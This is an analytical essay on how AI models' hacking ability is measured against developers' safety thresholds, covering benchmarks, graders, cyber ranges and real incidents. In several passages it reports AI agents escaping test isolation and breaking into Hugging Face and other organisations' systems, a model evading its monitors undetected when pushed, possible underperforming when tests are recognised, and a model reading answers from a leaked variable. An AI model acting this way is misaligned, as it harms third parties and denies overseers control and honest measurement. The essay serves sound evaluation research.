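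How much memorization matters depends on the threshold. For a threshold about N-days, recalling known flaws is part of the ability, because a remembered flaw endangers the owner of an outdated browser as much as a newly discovered one. The first condition for Critical requires zero-days, which nobody has published, so a perfect score that depends partly on memory is weaker evidence that a model meets that condition.

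Contamination can also distort trends. Some of the older models' Cybench scores that Irregular cites were later adjusted downwards because of contamination. If the newer scores need a similar correction and haven't had one, part of the rise from 10% to 82% comes from contamination rather than ability.

### Fresh flaws and their shelf life

To test Astra without this problem, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. Astra ran its own code on far more of these tasks than Sol did and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. Memory may therefore explain part of Astra's 100% on the original benchmark, but it does not explain the model's lead over Sol or the zero-days.

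Wang and colleagues provide similar evidence for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. They describe a V8 flaw reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 started from five lines of code that caused a crash only in a debugging build of V8, and turned them into an exploit that ran a program of its choice in the ordinary version. This required new work, but the researchers had switched off several standard protections, and the model failed when they switched them back on.

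A set of 20 flaws, like AISI's six longest tasks, gives imprecise results. If a model exploited 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 27% to 73%.

The set will also become outdated within months, because researchers will publish accounts of the flaws and developers will train the next models on those accounts. Some information may enter the training data even before a flaw is disclosed, because V8's code is public and a fix can appear there before the full report is published. OpenAI will therefore need a new set for each generation of models.

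Scores on different sets of flaws are hard to compare, such as Irregular's July and September results for Sol. If Astra had exploited 70% of the summer set and its successor exploited 80% of the winter set, OpenAI could also run Astra on the winter set, as it ran Sol on the summer set. This would show which model is stronger, but not whether 80% on the winter set is equivalent to 80% on the summer set.

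Automation makes new sets easier to build. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that collects newly disclosed flaws and has AI agents rebuild the vulnerable software. Automatic checks then confirm that a known input triggers each flaw and that the official fix stops it. The supply of suitable flaws is still limited. The researchers started with 450 security reports about V8 and got 103 usable tasks.

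A developer can instead commission new software for the test, which avoids waiting for new flaws. SRE-Bench uses 19 privately developed programs, compiled and protected in different ways to make 262 challenges. Contamination should not be a problem, because the programs were never public. But Astra solved about 260 of the challenges (99.2%) the first time OpenAI reported results on SRE-Bench, so the benchmark has almost no room left to measure a stronger model.

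### What the grader counts

SEC-bench Pro shows how much a score can depend on the grader. Its 344 tasks cover the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines in Chrome (V8) and Firefox. The model receives the source code, the type of flaw and the kind of error to expect, and has 90 minutes to write an input that triggers the flaw. It does not have to turn the flaw into an exploit.

A crash doesn't prove that the model found the right flaw. Lee and colleagues compared three automatic methods of deciding whether it did with final verdicts that they checked by hand. The table shows how each method would have changed GPT-5.5's score on the same attempts at the 137 Linux tasks.

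| Grader | What earns credit | Tasks credited | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash only | Any crash in the flawed version | 116 | 85% |
| Before and after | A crash in the flawed version and a clean run in the fixed one | 52 | 38% |
| AI judge | A crash that the judge traces to the right flaw | 102 | 74% |
| Final verdict | As above, with errors corrected by hand | 106 | 77% |

If a developer had set its threshold at 50%, the choice of grader would have decided whether GPT-5.5 crossed it.

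The crash-only rule is too generous, especially to weak models, which produce many irrelevant crashes. Under this rule, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 got credit for seven V8 flaws but had triggered only two.

The before-and-after rule rejected 204 of 464 valid results across all the models, though it sounds more rigorous and other popular benchmarks use it. In one rejected result, the model triggered the right flaw in the Linux kernel, but the kernel still crashed after the official fix because the fix had left a related flaw in place. The rule lowered the scores of the strongest models most, so it would have been most misleading for the models closest to a threshold.

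The AI judge compares what happens in the flawed, fixed and latest versions. Across all models, 99.1% of the results it credited were valid, and it credited 97.2% of the valid results.

OpenAI nevertheless found that the benchmark's public grader could not trace flaws to their source accurately enough, which limited the scores models could get. It added a second AI agent that reviews how the model reached its answer and checks whether repairing the relevant source files stops the input from working. OpenAI used an earlier version of the benchmark that covered only the two browser engines. Its finding is hard to reconcile with that of Lee and colleagues, who found no remaining errors by their judge on those engines. The findings may differ because OpenAI's newer models found less obvious routes to the flaws than the models Lee and colleagues tested. If so, a grader's accuracy on one generation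 of models does not reliably predict its accuracy on the next.

On ExploitGym, how models compare also depends on whether the AI judge checks that they used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 strings but used the intended flaw for 120 of them. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is 8% if every retrieved string counts, but 31% if only those obtained through the intended flaw count.

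The researchers checked their judges against human experts on 58 successful attempts. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time. One built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times, wrongly accepting two of the 28 attempts that the experts found had exploited an unrelated flaw. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview tests and used only the Claude judge. At a rate of two errors in 58, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, which is too few to affect its lead.

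*ExploitBench* argues that software checks like its own are more consistent than AI judges, and that they match the intended task by design, so nobody has to filter out shortcuts afterwards. Astra's use of the remembered flaw shows that the second claim is too strong. The software correctly confirmed that Astra had run its own code, but did not check which flaw it had used. ExploitGym's judge would probably have rejected the same attempt.

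### Shortcuts and test recognition

Models sometimes look for answers outside the task, which could give them a higher score than their skill at the task deserves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, the company's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during hacking tests that included ExploitGym, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. For Astra, OpenAI used a version of ExploitGym that stays offline throughout. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and OpenAI suggests treating such results much like contaminated ones. Recognising the test could raise a model's score if it attempts an attack that it would refuse outside a test, or lower the score if it holds back to appear less capable.

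### Private tests on real software

Many evaluators think that most of these problems come from old public benchmarks, and that testers should use private tasks, recent flaws and real products instead. Slater told Axios that his company had concluded by the end of 2025 that public hacking benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". His company sells AI-run security testing, so it benefits from the view that standard tests are inadequate, but OpenAI's decision to retire its own tests supports his claim.

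FrontierCyber, Irregular's new private suite of real products, has no published solutions that a model could have memorized. Any successful route counts, so the grader doesn't have to decide whether the model used the right flaw. Astra's results there are therefore better evidence of what it can break into than its perfect score on ExploitBench.

They don't prevent saturation, however. Sol solved one of the 22 challenges in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench and Astra solved ten, so two more gains of that size would exhaust the benchmark. FrontierCyber still has harder tasks left, since neither model solved any of its seven Elite challenges. But seven failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 35% on tasks of that kind, at one-sided 95% confidence, so they don't show that Astra is far from solving such tasks.

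Shortcuts may become a bigger problem because a model that is good at breaking out of real products may also be good at breaking out of the test. Slater said models' attempts to escape already make them harder to test in isolation.

Private tests are also hard to maintain. A large developer can afford to run a benchmark. *ExploitBench* gives an average of $204 per run for Mythos Preview, so three runs on each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000. But building the tasks takes scarce specialists, and a test on a real product becomes less useful once a model succeeds. When a model finds a zero-day, the testers report it and the manufacturer fixes it. If the testers then update the product, they lose a route that they know to be possible. If they keep the old version, the flaw is now public and may be in a later model's training data.

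Keeping test tasks secret protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking them. Irregular keeps its test designs private and shares only aggregate results, so readers have to trust its judgement of which challenges are hard. It also works closely with the companies whose models it tests. The public would be equally unable to check a classified government test. According to Axios, US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking advanced models.

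Public benchmarks have the advantage that outside researchers can check them for faults. Kang and colleagues could show that changing the scaffold doubled a model's score because they could download ExploitBench and run it themselves. Lee and colleagues could measure the errors of different graders because they had the models' answers. If a private suite has the same faults, only its owner and the few organisations with access can find them.

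Evaluators could get some of both benefits by publishing private tasks after retiring them. Outsiders could then check how hard the tasks were and whether the grader had worked, though only after the developer had made its decision. Testers could also keep a few secret tasks unchanged from one version of the test to the next, to show whether the new set is harder than the old one. These shared tasks would have to be hard enough to stay informative across several generations of models, but models went from almost no successes on Irregular's hard tier to 60% in about half a year.

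## Whether test conditions resemble a real attack

Even with fresh tasks and an accurate grader, a test can be misleading because its conditions differ from those of a real attack. Some critics think tests understate models' abilities because testers limit how long a model may work and give it simple tools. Others think the results are too high because nobody defends the simulated networks.

The same test can underestimate a model by giving it too small a budget and overestimate it by leaving out defenders. A model that fails to break into a copy of the veterinary clinics' network might succeed with ten times the budget, but the clinics' IT staff might still remove it from the real network within an hour. We can't assume the two errors cancel out, because nobody knows how large either one is.

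### Budgets and tools

AISI allows a model 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons, but up to 100 million on its cyber ranges. It keeps the smaller cap to compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. Even 100 million may be too few, since AISI expects performance to keep improving beyond that budget, especially for recent models.

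Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run on AISI's hardest range, costing $168. At that rate, a cap of 2.5 million tokens limits spending to about $6, and a cap of 100 million limits it to about $230. A criminal hoping for a $500,000 ransom would have little reason to stop at either amount.

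Different token budgets also make results from the same institute hard to combine. Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on AISI's expert-tier puzzles with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, which is 20 times the cap AISI uses for time horizons.

The budget can also change how fast models seem to improve. Suppose an old model solves 20% of a set of tasks on any budget, while a new one solves 40% on a small budget and 70% on a large one. The success rate would double on the small budget and more than triple on the large one. AISI used a small budget when it estimated that time horizons double every 4.7 months, so it may have understated the pace.

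Testers can't try every token budget, but they can plot success against tokens spent and see whether the curve has flattened. On AISI's first range, models kept making progress at every budget AISI tried, so the curve had not flattened. A score from a rising curve is only a lower bound on the model's ability. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, although a better scaffold might still raise the score.

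AISI uses a simple scaffold for its time horizons, which lowers the scores further. In the Stanford trial, GPT-5 scored almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in a simpler scaffold. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that assessments should cover the model together with its tools and its freedom to act. Booz Allen, a US defence consultancy, would profit from the faster build-up of AI attack and defence that it recommends, but the ARTEMIS result supports it on this point.

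Attackers may have help that testers leave out. AISI kept its hardest range offline, so the models couldn't look anything up. It also gave them no human partner, although it thinks a person steering the model could improve the results. The range therefore measures what the model can do alone, not how much it would help a skilled attacker.

### Safeguards switched off

AISI tested the models on that range without the safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. This is the right way to test for a capability threshold, because OpenAI uses the threshold to decide which safeguards a model needs. If testers left the safeguards on, a model could fall below the threshold because of the protections the threshold is supposed to require.

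Results from tests without safeguards are a poor guide to what a criminal can do with the public product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, AISI tested a pre-release version, and the model then launched with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access.

But safeguards may not stop attackers for long. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique for bypassing the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. Users of open-weight models can also remove the safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Results from tests without safeguards are therefore a rough forecast of what attackers will soon be able to do with models they can download.

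### One success in several tries

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success just as they raise a benchmark score. GPT-5.5 completed one of AISI's ranges in 3 of 10 runs. If its true success rate is 30% and attempts are independent, it has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries (1 − 0.7^4) and a 97% chance in ten (1 − 0.7^10).

But the 30% success rate comes from only ten runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 7% to 65%. Across that range, the chance of at least one success in four tries varies from 24% to 99%.

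The attempts may not be independent either. Each run on a range starts with an untouched network, whereas a failed attack on a real company can leave traces. Suppose that each failure has a 50% chance of alerting the defenders, who then lock the attacker out for good. An attempt then fails unnoticed 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5), and the chance of success in four tries is

0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35^2 + 0.35^3) ≈ 45%

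Ten tries at the same network would raise the chance of breaking in only to 46%. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays could instead attack ten similar networks once each and would break into three on average.

Repeated attempts make it harder to say when a model has matched a professional. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range that GPT-5.5 completed three times. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for penetration testers, that comes to $1,200. If each attempt by a model cost $200, took 15 hours and succeeded 30% of the time, the model would need an average of about $670 and 50 hours to succeed once, running one attempt at a time, so it would be cheaper than the expert but slower.

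The model is less likely to succeed on a single attempt than a professional who nearly always succeeds. But it costs less, at about $670 per success for an average of 3.3 attempts. Running the attempts one after another would take 50 hours on average, or just over two days, because the model works through the night. A professional working eight hours a day would take two and a half days. Running ten attempts at once would give a 97% chance of success within 15 hours, but would cost $2,000, more than the professional.

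The most relevant measure of performance depends on the attack. Success on the first try matters most against an alert defender, who may not allow a second. Cost matters most for crimes such as ransomware, where attackers can choose among thousands of victims, and elapsed time matters most when defenders are hurrying to install a fix. OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't specify a number of attempts, a cost or a time limit, so a developer could reasonably use the same ten test runs to conclude either that a model has reached the threshold or that it hasn't.

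### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The range in this example is The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps across the ten runs, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 runs. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an organisation with industrial equipment, provides better evidence. The earlier version never finished it and got stuck in the ordinary office systems, while the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 runs.

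On long attacks, small differences in a model's reliability at each step greatly change how often it finishes. If a model had one try at each of the 32 steps and the same chance of success at each, it would need a 96.3% chance at each step to finish 30% of its runs, and a 98.4% chance to finish 60%.

A defender could have an equally large effect. Suppose a security team has a 2% chance of noticing and stopping the model at each step. The model then has about a 52% chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed, and a 60% success rate falls to 31%. With a 5% chance at each step, it falls to 12%. These figures are only an illustration, because real models can retry failed steps and some steps are easier to notice than others. But they show that a model's success rate on a network without defenders is a poor guide to its success rate on a defended one.

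Neither range had active defenders. AISI gave the models network access at the start, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with SpecterOps, a US security company. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The simulated company encrypts or signs its internal traffic, has a separate computer for administrators, and runs automatic protection on its machines. Most importantly, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the testers planted no route to the goal.

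When designers plant an attack route in a test range, they guarantee that a solution exists and decide roughly how hard it is to find. On the Zero Energy range, a model had to find something the designers had overlooked. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route either, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

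AISI gave three OpenAI models the goal of taking control of the research department's Windows systems, with no other guidance. Two of them succeeded in every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI spent five months building the range's network, which is a different job from breaking into it, though some news coverage compared that time with the five-hour run. AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts,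 so Sol's failures don't show that the range was beyond its ability.

The two Astra models succeeded equally often, but the newer one took a little over a third as long and cost about 40% as much. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with it.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its success rate on this network above about 78% (one-sided 95% confidence). This is much weaker evidence about hardened networks in general, because all twelve runs were against the same one. The models' methods are more informative about how they would do on other networks. AISI reports that they formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen any model do on its earlier ranges. A model that works this way is more likely to cope with an unfamiliar network than one that only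 repeats known techniques.

However, the result has a serious flaw: an error in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems from the start, like intruders who already had a foothold but no login details. The NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route through the network as designed, but the network the models attacked differed from that design, so some of their success may come from the error. They still had to get from that foothold to the goal without a password, and Sol failed to do so.

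The error also affects how the result compares with OpenAI's threshold. AISI thinks its findings support the Critical rating, particularly the condition about carrying out new "end-to-end" attacks on hardened targets. An attack that starts inside the network is hard to call end-to-end because it leaves out the first stage. If an intruder got that foothold some other way, such as by tricking a receptionist over the telephone, a person would have carried out that part of the attack. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version, which should show how much the error mattered.

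Zero Energy was also less secure than "hardened" suggests. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well with the software simulating the network. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the machines lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy would not meet Meta's example of a well-protected network, which includes fully patched software.

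Other differences from a real company's network could have made the range either easier or harder to attack. The range was small and had no cloud services, so the models had less to search, but it also had no staff to deceive and no forgotten old machines to exploit.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for budgets and tools, since more of either could only help the models, but correcting the setup error or adding the missing protections could lower the success rate.

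### The missing defenders

The biggest difference between the range and a well-run company is that the range had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts or disconnect machines. Its automatic protection could block some actions. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would also have to "avoid or outpace" a security team.

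Whether a model could outpace a defending team depends on the team's working hours. If GPT-6.2 Astra started a run of median length at six on a Friday evening, it would reach its goal at about half past nine on Saturday morning. The veterinary clinics' IT staff would find out on Monday, while a bank with analysts on duty all night would have 15 hours to notice. According to Diario TI, the NCSC thinks that attacks like these would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

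The ranges give little indication of how well a model could avoid detection. If setting off alerts carries no penalty, a model may be noisy even if it could hide. It might also be able to stay hidden but take much longer, in which case the 15.4 hours would be too low for a guarded network. Irregular does test evasion separately, but with short, self-contained tasks.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring as a weakness of CTF tasks and describes AISI's plans for ranges with defensive tools. Zero Energy has some of these tools but no defenders.

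Cost is only part of the explanation. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each would take one analyst about 185 hours, or about $11,000 at $60 an hour. Making the runs comparable would be harder, because analysts who know that a test is under way are more alert than usual, and after the first attack they know what to look for in the second.

An AI defender could start each run with no memory of the last, but it might be unrealistically strict, because in a simulation it can disconnect every suspicious machine without stopping a real business. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks defenders cannot automate as freely as attackers because they risk breaking the systems they protect. A fair test would therefore have to penalise the defender for outages as well as break-ins.

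Testers would also have to decide how good the defenders should be, because "defended" is as vague as "hardened". The answer depends on whom the threshold is meant to protect. Many real organisations have little more active defence than a test range with no defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. The lack of defenders is a minor fault if the threshold concerns crime against small businesses. If it concerns critical infrastructure, the main question is whether an AI system could succeed against active defenders, and a test without them can't answer it.

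A tester could run the same range with no defenders, with a team of defenders working office hours, and with a team on duty around the clock. If the model's success rate stayed near 100% in all three cases, the objection that tests lack defenders would be much weaker. If the rate collapsed even with the office-hours team, results like those from Zero Energy would apply mainly to poorly monitored companies.

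### What real attacks add

Real attacks seem a natural check on the tests because they involve actual defenders. The NCSC made three statements about such attacks in November and December 2026.

On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, he says this would be because attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us".

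Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that the rise had begun. Since September, attackers had targeted organisations in several sectors using AI agents that were originally penetration-testing tools. Some attacks broke into systems or disrupted services. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the attackers combined these tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

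The attacks were technically unimpressive. They relied on easy openings such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Most didn't need N-day exploits, which target publicly known vulnerabilities. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the tools can find in minutes a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

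The third statement came on 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own. These judgements are compatible, since many company networks are neither hardened nor well guarded.

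AI agents have also broken into real systems without being asked. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's production database, and ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations' systems. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*, though some of those incidents may not have been break-ins. These cases show that models can succeed outside simulations. They don't give a success rate, because nobody has published how many systems the agents failed to enter or how well protected the breached ones were.

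### Why incidents don't settle the level of ability

Attackers usually take the easiest way in, so easy attacks would dominate whether or not the model could manage hard ones. If the clinics' records server still has its default password, a thief has no reason to spend $168 on original research. The NCSC's November statements therefore don't show that models can't yet carry out novel attacks.

Criminals also can't use the best models freely. Help Net Security reports the NCSC's estimate, based on AISI's work, that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months. On that estimate, the open models available to attackers in November 2026 would be about as capable as the leading models of May to July. Those models came before GPT-6 Astra, and the July model, Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Attacks from that autumn are therefore mostly evidence about an earlier generation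 of models.

Annual figures are even older. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives the NCSC's total for the year to 31 August 2026 as 1,831 reported attacks, 80 of them nationally significant. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days later, so the figures cover only the period before its release.

Some attacks that use unknown flaws may also go undetected and so never appear in any statistics. A victim who does find an intrusion may be unable to tell whether a person or a model carried it out.

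A small calculation shows how little the absence of novel attacks proves. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that current models can carry out such attacks against guarded companies. If they can, the assessor expects a 10% chance of a confirmed public case within three months, because the best models have safeguards and easier targets are plentiful. If they can't, the chance of a case that looks like one is 1%. After three months without a case, the probability that the models have the ability is

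(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

The assessor has learned almost nothing. The assessor would learn more if criminals had unrestricted access to the best models and investigators caught most attacks. If that made the chance of a confirmed case 90%, three months without one would cut the probability from 50% to about 9%.

A rise in attacks is just as hard to interpret. Suppose criminals using an automated tool break into 1% of the companies they attack. If the tool becomes free and they attack 10,000 companies instead of 1,000, break-ins rise from 10 to 100, even though the tool has not improved. Free penetration-testing agents appeared in 2026, shortly before the rise that the NCSC reported, so cheaper access could explain much of it. Such a rise still matters for a threshold based on uplift, because there are more victims, but it is little evidence of whether a model has reached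 professional level.

Even a serious incident may reveal little about the model involved. Prime Minister Andy Burnham described an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions as "AI-enabled", and CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports that some of the department's services were still offline a week later. "AI-enabled" could mean that an agent carried out the whole intrusion or that somebody used a chatbot to write a convincing email. The damage isn't enough to tell which happened, because a clumsy attack on a fragile system can cause a longer outage than a skilled attack on a resilient one.

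## Whether a fixed test or expert judgement should decide

Neither laboratory tests nor real attacks give a clear measure of a model's hacking ability, but the developer has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. It can commit to a test in advance and accept the result, as in METR's template, which uses eight-hour tasks. Or it can wait for all the results and ask experts to weigh them, as OpenAI does for its Critical level.

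### Why fix the test in advance

The developer gets the results after it has paid for the training, when it wants to sell the model. If the threshold is a phrase like "many hardened systems", the developer can conclude, perhaps sincerely, that a model that broke into two products hasn't reached it. This would be harder if the developer had written down beforehand which products the model would attack, how many attempts it would get and how many successes would meet the threshold. Anyone else with access to the model could then also repeat the test.

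Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add that when thresholds are too vague for outsiders to compare, one company can adopt a looser threshold while claiming the same commitment to safety. Its competitors then come under pressure to loosen theirs. They also point out that a company can drop a threshold defined only in words. Anthropic's old policy put off setting an exact threshold for hacking, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. A company can abandon a fixed test too, but people are more likely to notice.

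A fixed scheme can also include an earlier warning threshold. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) uses "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" for threat scenarios that could lead to them. A model past a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one past a red line should not be developed or deployed further until the risk is under control. The laboratory tested 18 models available by July 2025 on CTFs and on building exploits unaided, and found none past the yellow line for hacking. That result is out of date because later models have done far more.

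The gap between the yellow and red lines is useful because it gives warning. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a yellow line at a quarter of the red line's horizon gives about nine months' notice. A single release can use up much of that time, as Astra's jump on Sandbox Bench suggests. The coloured lines also didn't remove the need for judgement. For biological and chemical risks, Shanghai AI Lab said only that it could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

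### The first full completion as a trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose a specific test for hacking. A model would trigger extra safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, using up to 100 million tokens per run. This is the lowest of several levels, and the higher ones cover finding flaws autonomously and breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. The proposal is a minimum that companies could exceed, and it doesn't determine whether a model may be released.

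They chose "any completion" over a rate such as 5% because no model released before 2026 had ever finished the range, and because a company can always dispute why the line is at 5% and not 8%. To keep one lucky run from deciding the matter, they set the trigger to fire when the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero.

This precaution doesn't work. With the type of interval they specify (Clopper–Pearson), the lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success. For one completion in *n* runs, the lower end of a 95% interval is

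1 − 0.975^(1/n)

which is about 0.25% for ten runs and stays positive however many runs there are. One lucky run is therefore enough. To prevent that, the rule would need the lower end to exceed some positive rate, which brings back the argument about 5% or 8%. The table applies both versions to the results that Anterola and colleagues list.

| Model | Full completions | Lower end of 95% interval | Any completion | Lower end above 5% |
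|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0% | No | No |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 10 | 0% | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 2.5% | Fires | No |
| Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26% | Fires | Fires |

Such a rule can be sensitive to which count is used. Another count gives GPT-5.5 three completions in ten, which would put the lower end of the confidence interval at 6.7% and trigger the stricter version as well.

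The number of runs matters just as much. A model that finishes 3% of the time has a 26% chance of at least one completion in ten runs and a 78% chance in fifty, so a company that wanted to keep its model below the threshold would run the test as few times as it could. Anterola and colleagues therefore require testers to register the number of runs, the token budget and the scaffold beforehand. This requirement does more than the confidence interval to make the test trustworthy.

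A bigger limitation is that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both completed the range by the time the proposal appeared in July 2026, so the trigger could no longer serve as an early warning for the leading models. It also can't separate OpenAI's High level from Critical. The top rung could, but the proposal describes that rung in words, including "hardened", that take judgement to apply.

### Why weigh the evidence instead

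The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on any single test, largely because tests saturate, leak into training data and leave out defenders, as earlier sections described. A fixed test keeps whichever of these faults it had when the developer adopted it. If OpenAI had tied its rating to the CTF collection it has since retired, Astra's result would have shown only that the model had passed a level its predecessors had also passed.

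A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this without being caught. OpenAI did not find that Astra does it unprompted, but the result weakens any rule under which a low score automatically clears a model. Experts who read the transcripts could also be fooled, though they have more evidence than a score alone.

Tests that look mechanical still involve a good deal of judgement. Irregular's FrontierCyber looks like a simple count of challenges solved, but human experts help grade what the models do, and an AI agent reads the transcripts against examples that experts have marked, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). Irregular also estimates each challenge's difficulty before any model tries it. Using a fixed test therefore means making some of the judgements earlier,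 before anyone knows which answer would suit the company. This is an advantage, but it does not make the result fully objective.

OpenAI's biology tests combine fixed marks with judgement. Most have an "indicative threshold", a pass mark that informs the decision without settling it. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the mark is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates, and Astra scored 48.4%. For three of the harder tests, OpenAI set the marks after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to revise them. It gives no such marks for its hacking tests, so a reader can't tell what score would have kept Astra below Critical.

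Judgement also helps find faults in a test that the score alone would not reveal. OpenAI retired another biology test partly because staff reading the transcripts saw that some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable name that the testers had left in the environment.

Two groups of competent experts can judge the same evidence differently, and a company can choose which group to ask. An expert panel is also hard to hold to its earlier decisions if it never has to state its reasoning in numbers.

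### Acting before being sure

Fixed tests and expert judgement are usually described as ways to find out whether a model has reached professional-level hacking ability, but a developer has to decide what to do while it doesn't know. Decision theory has a simple rule for this.

Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed. If the developer adds safeguards and the model has not crossed, it suffers the cost of a false alarm, C_false. If it does nothing and the model has crossed, the cost is that of a miss, C_miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and waiting has one of p × C_miss, so acting is cheaper when

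p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as harmful.

Under the rule, a developer "cannot rule out" Critical when the probability that its model has reached that level is high enough to justify precautions. Taken literally, the phrase would apply even to a model with a one-in-a-million chance of being at Critical. A developer that says it can't rule out Critical may still think the model is probably below it, and it can be right to take precautions anyway.

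The rule also explains why different precautions should start at different times. A small probability justifies encrypting a model's files, which is cheap, but stopping the company's largest training run is expensive and needs a higher probability. If a single threshold triggers every precaution, the cheap ones will start too late or the expensive ones too early.

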